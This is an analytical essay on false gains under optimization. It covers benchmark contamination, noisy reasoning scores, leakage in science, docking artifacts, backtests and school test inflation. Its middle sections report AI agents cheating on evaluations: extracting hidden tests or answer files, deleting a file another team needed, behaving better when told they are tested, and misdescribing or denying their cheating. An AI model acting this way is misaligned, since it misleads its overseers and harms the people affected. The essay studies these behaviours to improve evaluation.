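In these results, reuse of the ImageNet test seems to have inflated scores too little to detect, although theory allows for a larger effect. The old test that most researchers used has 50,000 images. For a test of that size, the formula from Gallego's kernel study allows a score to be as much as 8 points too high after 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

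The formula covers the worst case, though, and ordinary research is usually far from the worst case. Gallego's attack requires programs that do well on chosen groups of test cases and badly on others. A change to an image classifier rarely has such uneven effects, because it tends to help on many kinds of picture or on none. Researchers also usually try a change because they have some reason to think it will help in general.

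Language models give less reason for comfort because they raise three concerns that weren't serious with a 2012 image classifier. Some of their best-known mathematics tests have 30 or 40 problems instead of thousands. Their training data comes from the web, which may already contain the test questions. An agent with a command line can sometimes read the answers.

### Practising for the exam

Even if a model has never seen the test questions, its developers may have trained it on questions of the same kind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how much this matters. They don't regard such training as cheating, since closing the gap between predicting text and answering questions is a legitimate aim.

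They tested 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They fitted the accuracy $A$ with

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $c$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is $\theta$, the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power.

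The newer models' advantage over older ones was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each test. Older models gained a lot from the training and newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

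They also reproduced the effect on purpose by training copies of the older models on the practice questions. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When both groups then received the full practice training, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

Memorized test questions could have produced the same pattern, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage when scored that way, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. The content was the same in both versions, so memory of particular questions is an unlikely explanation, and the newer models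 seem to have been better at multiple choice.

A re-test like the second ImageNet would not catch this, because models trained on multiple-choice questions would keep their lead on a newly written set. Whether the gain is genuine depends on what the scores are meant to show. The benefit is real for someone who wants a model to answer such questions without further training. But it is mostly a mistake to take the scores as evidence that developers have learned to get more out of the same computing power, at least for the models in this study.

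### Reasoning gains, measured again

In early 2025, many groups reported that a little reinforcement learning had made small models much better at mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the published models under one set of conditions.

The researchers first measured how much a score moves when nothing important has changed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model gets different scores in different runs. Many groups had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If its results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 7 points without any improvement in the model. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score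 by up to 8 points. Adjusting the randomness of the word choices changed scores by up to 15 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore averaged ten runs on each contest and used the best settings for each model. They also added the 2025 AIME, which was too new for most of the original reports. The table gives the gain over each model's starting point, in percentage points, calculated from their averages.

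| Model | Kind of training | Gain on 2024 AIME | Gain on 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| s1.1 | Worked solutions | 6.7 | 13.7 |
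| OpenThinker | Worked solutions | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the Open-RS models, which had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, and found no significant gain on any of those tests. They confirmed DeepScaleR's gain. They also confirmed the gains of models trained on worked solutions written by a larger model, which were among the largest gains of the models they tested.

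Run-to-run noise still leaves an error of about two points in each of these gains, so STILL-3's 1.7-point gain may be due to chance. Scores also depend on which 30 problems a contest happens to contain, and extra runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

LIMR and Oat-Zero look like the clearest cases of a gain limited to one test. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, but the evidence supports only a suspicion. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of the 2024 contest problems from memory. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the 2024 contest and 8.7% on the 2025 one, so the newer problems may also have been too hard for a modest improvement to show. Oat-Zero gained 17 points on Minerva and 15 on OlympiadBench, two other mathematics tests, so its training probably did something useful.

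The size of a reported gain also depends on the starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues, in their work on random rewards, had measured the same model on the same problems at 49.4% and reported a gain of 29.1 points from correct rewards. Had they started from 64.3% and ended at the same score, the gain would have been 14.2 points, about half. The choice of comparison model matters too. The best of the three reinforcement-learning versions in the re-test scored 79.4%, about 15 points above the raw model but 3.5 points below the 82.9% scored by the developers' instruction-trained version, which people could already download.

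Open Reasoner Zero, which started from a general-purpose Qwen model, was an exception. It beat the instruction-following version by 6.7 to 8.9 points on five of the six tests and scored 3.3 points lower on Minerva.

### Leakage in other sciences

Re-analysis has exposed similar problems in research that uses machine learning as a tool. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects earlier reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

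Several studies had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the analyses and found leakage. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information about the test cases reached the model. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better than logistic regression.

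The civil-war result is a confirmed false gain, because the advantage disappeared when someone found the fault and removed it. The count of 294 papers is weaker evidence of how common such faults are, because it includes only papers that a reviewer chose to examine, in fields where someone had already found problems. It therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all papers affected.

### One evaluation, three answers

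With AI agents, checking what the agent did is often more useful than testing it on fresh data. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on this check.

METR summarizes an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. It collects software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

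GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
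|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 | outside the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the answers are so far apart. Suppose an agent tries ten long tasks. It solves two without cheating, fails three and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluators leave those tasks out, and 70% if it counts as success. When few tasks are long and the agent cheats on many of them, the way evaluators score cheating can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

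Each method also assumes something about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent would never have solved those tasks, which underrates it if it sometimes took shortcuts out of convenience. Leaving the tasks out assumes they were no harder for the agent than other tasks of the same length. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

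METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. The cheating is well documented, but the model's real ability is still unknown. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

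### Which runs get read

An audit's result depends heavily on which runs the auditors read. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluators first checked runs with unusually high scores on a set of open-ended research tasks, since successful cheating should produce high scores, and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every run of OpenAI's o3 model in those families and found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and left the score low or ordinary.

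Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent tries to cheat in 200 of 1,000 runs and succeeds in 50. Those 50 runs and 50 honest runs make up the top hundred scores. An auditor who reads only the top hundred finds cheating in 50% of them. Across all runs, the agent tried to cheat in 20% and succeeded in 5%. A headline could accurately report any of these three figures.

The first figure matters most for judging whether a startling score is real, while the second is needed to understand how the agent behaves. METR's extra reading covered only task families where cheating had already been found, so it can't be used to estimate an overall rate either.

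Audits of cybersecurity tests have reported very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. One, by US government evaluators, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis then ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 runs audited. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer files in the testing system.

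Part of the spread comes from using different denominators. In the new audit, models solved 41.5% of all runs, 26.1% of them honestly, so successful cheating made up the remaining 15.4% of runs. That figure is fairer to compare with the earlier 0.3% of logs, and it is still about fifty times as high. The models, the tasks and the agents' internet access may also have differed, so the gap does not show that the earlier auditors missed 98% of the cheating. Kouremetis calls the new figure the ground truth, but it covers only 23 tasks.

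Telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate of attempts from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% under the strictest one. The remaining attempts shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Four models cheated more under the strictest prompt, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases may be chance.

Auditors can also miss kinds of cheating they don't know how to look for. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that its agent had been copying solutions from a record of later code changes, which the benchmark's designers had left in the test files. Poolside removed the record, read a further sample of runs and found several more kinds of cheating, so a count made after the first discovery would have been too low. No repair to the benchmark could have prevented some of the cheating found in that later sample.

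Auditors can recheck old results with automated searches. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, built a tool to search its past evaluation transcripts and found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. The number of runs such tools flag is not a reliable count of cheating, and a person usually has to confirm the flagged runs. METR warned that both of its ways of finding candidates, looking for high scores and asking another model to flag suspicious runs, had very high rates of false alarms.

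### Do the newest models cheat less?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, December 6, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Its source is almost certainly Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched that week. Three days earlier, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) had described Gray Swan's results in nearly the same words.

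Gray Swan gives agents ordinary jobs in which a shortcut is available. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with the agent trying each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

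| Model | Developer | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

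The order near the top is uncertain, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, and Opus 5.5 cheated much less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

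The same models cheated at quite different rates on other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another set of tempting tasks, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 was still the most honest model on that test, but both rates are well above Gray Swan's 4.1%.

peralice then took one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line changed it only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also behaves better when it works out for itself that it is being tested, its rate on any recognizable test will be lower than its rate in ordinary work. That is a suspicion drawn from one task and a couple of days' research, and peralice has since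 softened the post's original title, which called the model very paranoid.

In the same post, peralice reports at first mistaking several of the automatic grader's accusations for false alarms, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest. The code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, so an auditor who read only the model's account would have cleared it.

Older results vary just as much. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successor to Sonnet 4.5, cheated in 74% of runs in Prasad and colleagues' test with planted data shortcuts. The two tests are too different for these figures to show whether the newer model was much worse. Even within one study, the rate can depend heavily on the set-up. Vaid found that 44% of networked agents with a cheating neighbour cheated,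 compared with 2% of the others.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute confirm that cheating is widespread among models, but they don't show how often each model cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most denied it when asked. Even a model that cheats in only 1% of runs has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs, so these findings are compatible with low rates.

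Low cheating rates may also give less protection than they seem to when an optimizer keeps the best of many attempts, because a single cheat, like a rare bug, can produce the top score. Even at 0.8%, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, 100 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. But Gray Swan designed its scenarios to tempt models to cheat, so the rate in an ordinary search may well be lower.

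## Follow-up data from drug discovery, trading and schools

Most re-tests of AI systems compare one benchmark score with another. Chemists, investors and schools also optimize proxies, and in each field people have later compared the gains with a quite different kind of outcome: laboratory experiments in chemistry, prices recorded after the optimization in investing, and a second, low-stakes exam in schools.

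### Molecules that fool a docking score

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. Chemists look for candidates by *docking*, in which a program tries a model of a molecule in many positions inside a pocket of the protein and scores how well it fits. They then make some of the best-scoring molecules and test them. The score is rough because it has to be calculated quickly for enormous libraries of molecules. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) report that libraries of molecules that suppliers could make to order contain trillions of molecules, but docking every molecule becomes difficult beyond a few billion.

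A larger library contains more good molecules, but also more that exploit a flaw in the score. Suppose the flaw gives one molecule in ten million a higher score than any molecule could get by fitting its target well. A library of a billion contains about 100 of these, so a chemist who makes the 1,000 top-scoring molecules wastes a tenth of the work. A library of ten billion contains about 1,000, enough to fill all the top places.

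*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), by Brian Shoichet of the University of California, San Francisco, and collaborators, tested a way to catch such molecules by scoring the top ones again with a different method. A molecule that scores well because of an error in one formula probably won't benefit from an error in another. The main method used for rescoring, FACTS, estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently. On a plot of the two scores, most of the molecules that worked fell into one cluster, and the team treated molecules outside it as suspected artifacts.

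Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a detailed summary of the paper, describes two tests on AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. An earlier project had docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, then made and tested more than 1,400. Of the 268 tested molecules outside the cluster, 262 had shown no activity even at a high concentration.

The team then took 128 untested molecules with very high scores, labelled each as suspect or not, and made them all. None of the 39 suspect molecules inhibited the enzyme, but 51 of the other 89 (57%) did, 19 of them fairly strongly.

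Because the team tested both suspected and unsuspected molecules, the results can reveal both false alarms and missed failures. None of the 39 suspected molecules worked, though with so few tested, the true share of working molecules among suspects could still be as high as about 7%. Of the unsuspected molecules, 38 did nothing, so the check caught 39 of 77 failures, or about half. Some of those 38 may not have exploited anything, since a rough score is often just wrong. Dropping the suspects would have raised the success rate from 40% to 57%.

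The results depended on the choice of second method. GBMV, which takes more computing than FACTS, flagged at most 24 of the suspects and wrongly flagged 9 molecules that worked. AB-FEP, a much more detailed calculation of binding, flagged 37 suspects and no molecules that worked. The comparison is slightly unfair to both methods because FACTS was used to pick the suspects. In older data on nine other screens, FACTS flagged 7% to 19% of the top-ranked molecules, wrongly flagging one potent molecule in each of three screens. The advance test covered only one protein and one docking program.

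Laboratory results can also be false. AmpC is prone to false positives from molecules that clump together, so the team checked the ten strongest inhibitors for clumping and found it in one.

Larger libraries do still give better results, according to the blog medchemash's discussion of a study that compared library sizes by laboratory testing. But the second score may matter even more with the newest search methods. ChemSTEP, which Mailhot and colleagues introduced, docks a sample, picks high-scoring "beacons" and looks for similar molecules. In tests on eight proteins, it recovered over 75% of the high-scoring molecules while docking less than 5% of the library. If a beacon's score is an artifact, the search could also collect molecules similar to it.

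### Trading strategies after the backtest

A *backtest* runs a trading strategy on past prices to calculate what it would have earned. Investors often summarize the result with the Sharpe ratio,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - R_f}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R$ is the strategy's return, $R_f$ is the return on a safe investment and $\sigma_R$ measures how much the strategy's return fluctuates. The author of a strategy can change it and run the backtest again as often as they like. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a few attempts are enough to produce an impressive result. One year of data pins down an annual Sharpe ratio only to within about 1, so the best of ten worthless strategies will typically show a ratio of about 1.5, which many investors would find attractive.

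*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) followed up 888 trading strategies that users had written on Quantopian, a website for designing and backtesting them. Each strategy had at least six months of later data that its author could not have used to design it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

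The backtests predicted the later results poorly partly because those results are also noisy. Over six months, luck alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose the strategies' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. Even someone who knew every true ratio exactly could then account for only $0.25/(0.25 + 2) \approx 11\%$ of the variation in the later results. The backtests accounted for much less than that.

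Volatility, the largest past loss and the use of hedging in the backtests predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation in later results among strategies it had not been trained on. A portfolio chosen with this model did better than one made up of the strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios in the backtests.

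Quantopian's data also showed how much backtesting each author had done, which financial analysts and academics rarely report. The more an author had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Selection among noisy candidates would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the extra backtests caused the shortfall, because authors who test more may also write more complicated strategies.

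### Language models that remember the market

A language model can add another fault to a backtest, because its training data may cover the test period. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared results from the second and third quarters of 2021 with results from the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

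The agents still made money, but a rising market could explain that. If a hypothetical agent earned 40% in the first period and 20% in the second, its return fell by half, but its lead over the market fell by nearly three-quarters, from about 26 percentage points to 7.

Two six-month windows are too few to establish that memory caused the drop, since the agents might have suited 2021 better. Li and colleagues therefore tested for memory directly. GPT-4o and two other models averaged between 85% and 93% on questions about past prices and market events. The agents also kept 69% to 82% of their predictions when the researchers altered the prices, news or indicators they received. The second result is weaker evidence of memory, because an agent that always recommended buying would also keep its predictions without remembering anything.

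Li and colleagues provided the most direct evidence by deliberately creating the leak. They trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy fell by about a fifth on data that neither model had seen.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had memorized past stock movements. Without any market data, it guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

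Information can also leak through errors in timing. A headline published at 16:05 often ends up on the same row of a data file as that day's closing price, which the market set at 16:00. Wang tested a rule of buying a stock after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices by date and traded at the close, but lost 0.07% when it used the time of publication and traded at the next opening. The choice of stocks can leak information too. An equal investment in 56 of today's largest companies would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list contains companies that went on to do well.

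Wang then ran six models through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026 with the timing corrected. To separate skill from the effect of a rising market, Wang estimated *alpha*, the return left over after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The test could easily have missed some skill in a single run, because each run's alpha had a standard error of about 7%. Changing only the random seed shifted a model's total return by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

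These results suggest that memory doesn't always inflate a backtest. All six models had training data that reached past 2022, and some runs showed them real company names and dates, yet none earned a significant alpha in 2020 or 2022 either. A model may have memorized what happened to a stock without using that information when asked to manage a portfolio. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, likewise finds large drops in agents' performance after their training data ends but only modest inflation in forecasts based on news, so the effect of a leak seems to depend on how the agent works.

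*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites StockBench, another test on later data, which used prices from March to July 2025. Most of the agents failed to beat buying the stocks and holding them.

### Kentucky's two tests

In the early 1990s, Kentucky reformed its schools and introduced a new state test, KIRIS, with consequences for schools that did well or badly. Education Week (1994) reported that fourth-graders' average score across five subjects rose from 26.4 to 33.2 points in one year. Robert Sexton, who led a citizens' group that followed the reform, called the results encouraging but wanted to see long-term results.

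RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had really learned more. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) was a natural comparison because this federal test samples pupils in every state and has few consequences for schools. Koretz later told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test, KIRIS, between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, and he called the KIRIS gains "bogus".

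Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

The standard reply is that the two tests cover different material. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* makes this argument about Texas, where state scores also rose faster than NAEP scores. If teachers follow the state's curriculum, pupils should improve most on the test that matches it. That gain would be real but narrow, like a kernel speedup limited to the sizes its user needs.

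Koretz accepts part of this. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, concede that even meaningful gains will not fully carry over to another test, so the comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. But Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum does not protect it from inflation. Teachers can still concentrate on the parts of the curriculum they expect to be tested and on the usual form of the questions. In *Education Week* (2008), Koretz added that KIRIS was based on the state's standards and still produced some of the worst inflation on record.

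Different material can easily explain a smaller gain on the national test. It less convincingly explains why reading showed no gain, because children who had become much better readers should have done at least slightly better on any reasonable reading test.

Kentucky's average fourth-grade NAEP reading score did rise later, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, according to Lauress Wise. The gain of 5.9 points had a standard error of 2.1. Hoff and Manzo (1999) reported that only Kentucky, Colorado and Connecticut had improved significantly on both their 1992 and 1994 scores.

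This gain might instead have come from a change in who took the test. The share of pupils excluded because of disabilities or limited English had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%, and excluding weak readers raises the average. Federal officials hired Wise, who already did research for the state, to estimate from KIRIS scores how the missing pupils would have done. Education Week (1999) reported that the gain remained significant even in the worst case. Richard Innes, who had first raised the problem, rejected the premise of the analysis. The gain was probably real, but it can't be confidently credited to the reform.

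### How much school gains usually shrink

Kentucky was an extreme case. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares state test scores with NAEP scores across many states from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose faster by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, enough to make an average pupil appear to move from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Two earlier studies had put the gap at 0.08. Score inflation or differences in what the tests cover could explain the gap. Theories of inflation predict that it will be largest in the first years of a new test, while teachers are still learning what the test contains, and Kentucky fits that pattern.

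The state tests were still informative. After correcting for measurement error, Reardon and colleagues estimate that trends on state tests and on NAEP correlate at about 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, and possibly more. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so only about half the variation in its two-year changes reflects real differences between states. As a result, a state's own scores, once corrected for their usual inflation, can sometimes estimate the true change in NAEP better than the NAEP results do.

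Some researchers dispute the cause of score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes it to lax test security rather than high stakes. If that is right, schools could keep the rewards and secure the tests, but the early scores would be no more trustworthy.

### How close each outcome came to the target

Later trading returns came closest to the real target, since investors want money and nobody could have tuned a strategy to prices that did not yet exist. But returns are noisy, and the noise can take years to average out. Blocking an enzyme in a laboratory is further from the target, because a drug must also reach the enzyme inside a patient and do no harm, but the experiment shows fairly clearly whether each molecule blocks the enzyme. NAEP is another exam, so it is still a proxy for what children know, and excluding pupils, the practice in dispute, could raise its scores without teaching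 anybody.

The docking team also checked whether the candidates it rejected were any good, which AI researchers seldom do when they disqualify a suspicious result. Without data on the 39 failed molecules, nobody could have said whether the check was removing artifacts or good drugs. Quantopian's data cover hundreds of strategies by many authors and include how much testing went into each, whereas Gallego's kernel study had 65 runs by three models.

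In Kentucky, the timing of the comparison also mattered. In 1994, the reform looked like a triumph on state scores, but NAEP showed no progress in reading. A gain on NAEP appeared only in the 1998 results, four years after the state test had first suggested one.

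## What each check detects and what it misses

Most people with a large new gain can't wait years for a second test to confirm it, as Kentucky did. They can use checks that take minutes or days, but every check passes some false gains and rejects some real ones.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

Suppose an optimizer has produced 100 gains and 30 of them are false, about the share of Gallego's kernel gains that failed to transfer. A test catches 90% of the false gains and wrongly fails 10% of the real ones. It fails 27 false gains and 7 real ones, and passes 3 false gains and 63 real ones. So 95% of the gains that pass are real (63 of 66), and 79% of the gains that fail are false (27 of 34).

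A pass is stronger evidence than a failure here because real gains are more common than false ones. About a fifth of the gains that failed were real, so it is worth finding out why a gain failed before discarding it. If only 5 of the 100 gains had been false, most of the gains that failed would have been real (9.5 on average, compared with 4.5 false ones).

If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave 57 gains, 0.3 of them false. But if both tests run on the same faulty harness, they may both pass the same three false gains. The second test would then remove only real gains, and the share of false gains would rise slightly, from 4.5% to 5%.

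### Building a held-out test

A held-out test catches gains that depend on the particular cases the optimizer saw. It requires a set of fresh cases and one measurement of the final candidate, but a badly chosen case can make it worthless.

The case has to stay secret, but some of the kernel study's task descriptions disclosed such cases by accident. Rereading the instructions for such disclosures before a search starts takes almost no effort.

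A hidden test case can miss an exploit if it comes from a short public list, such as the standard widths of a hash, because a model can prepare for everything on the list. Sizes are easy to guess too. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels had special code for sizes that were powers of two, and the hidden test exposed them only because its sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two. The best hidden cases changed something a model could not look up, such as the distribution of the input data, or ran arithmetic that the search had never used.

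Besides checking correctness, the test should compare the new program's performance with the original's on the same case, because the new program can be correct there but slower.

Estimating a model's full benchmark score from a small sample of the benchmark saves money, but König and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates fail for the best-performing models. The winner of a long search may well be one of those models.

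Even a well-built held-out test misses any shortcut that works on both the visible and hidden cases, as some shortcuts in the April weak-to-strong study did. It also wrongly rejects real improvements when the test leaves no room for them to show.

### Rationing the feedback

A held-out test becomes less reliable each time someone uses its result to choose the next attempt. Writing a new test each time takes a lot of work, so two groups of computer scientists worked out how to reuse the same test more times.

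Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a procedure for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit answers and see a public score. It works like this:

1. Calculate the error rate of the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the entrant's best published result by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best result again.

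With a margin of one percentage point, the published error rate can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. The entrant never sees the small changes in error rate that would reveal individual answers.

To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt simulated an attacker who submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that get more than half right, and takes their majority vote on each question. Under ordinary scoring on 4,000 questions, the vote scored much better than chance, but it did no better than chance on the 8,000 questions not used for the public score. As in Gallego's attack, the inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, even an attack adapted to it inflated the score no more than would be expected from the luckiest random submission.

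In a replay of 1,785 real submissions to a contest on judging photographs, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original scoring. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants, but it doesn't show that they needed it. The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is also loose. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, it covers the published score only to within about 22 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin.

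The Ladder may help explain why years of reuse did so little damage to ImageNet. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers are in effect already following the procedure if they use a test only to see whether their latest program clearly beats the previous best.

An entrant can get around the limit by opening many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents creates the same problem if each agent has its own record of best scores, so the agents should share a single record.

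The *reusable holdout* is for analysts who want to ask many questions of the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, let the analyst work freely on the training data but consult the held-out data only through a program. When the analyst asks about a model's accuracy, for example, the program compares the training and held-out results. If they are close, it reports only that. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added.

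Confirmations use up very little of the held-out data's value. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the square as the rough limit on uses. *The Generic Holdout* gives a limit proportional to the size for ordinary reuse. Ten times as much held-out data would therefore allow about ten times as many ordinary uses, or about a hundred times as many with the reusable holdout.

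Pre-registration also prevents adaptation to the test, but Hardt considers it too restrictive for work in which each result suggests the next experiment.

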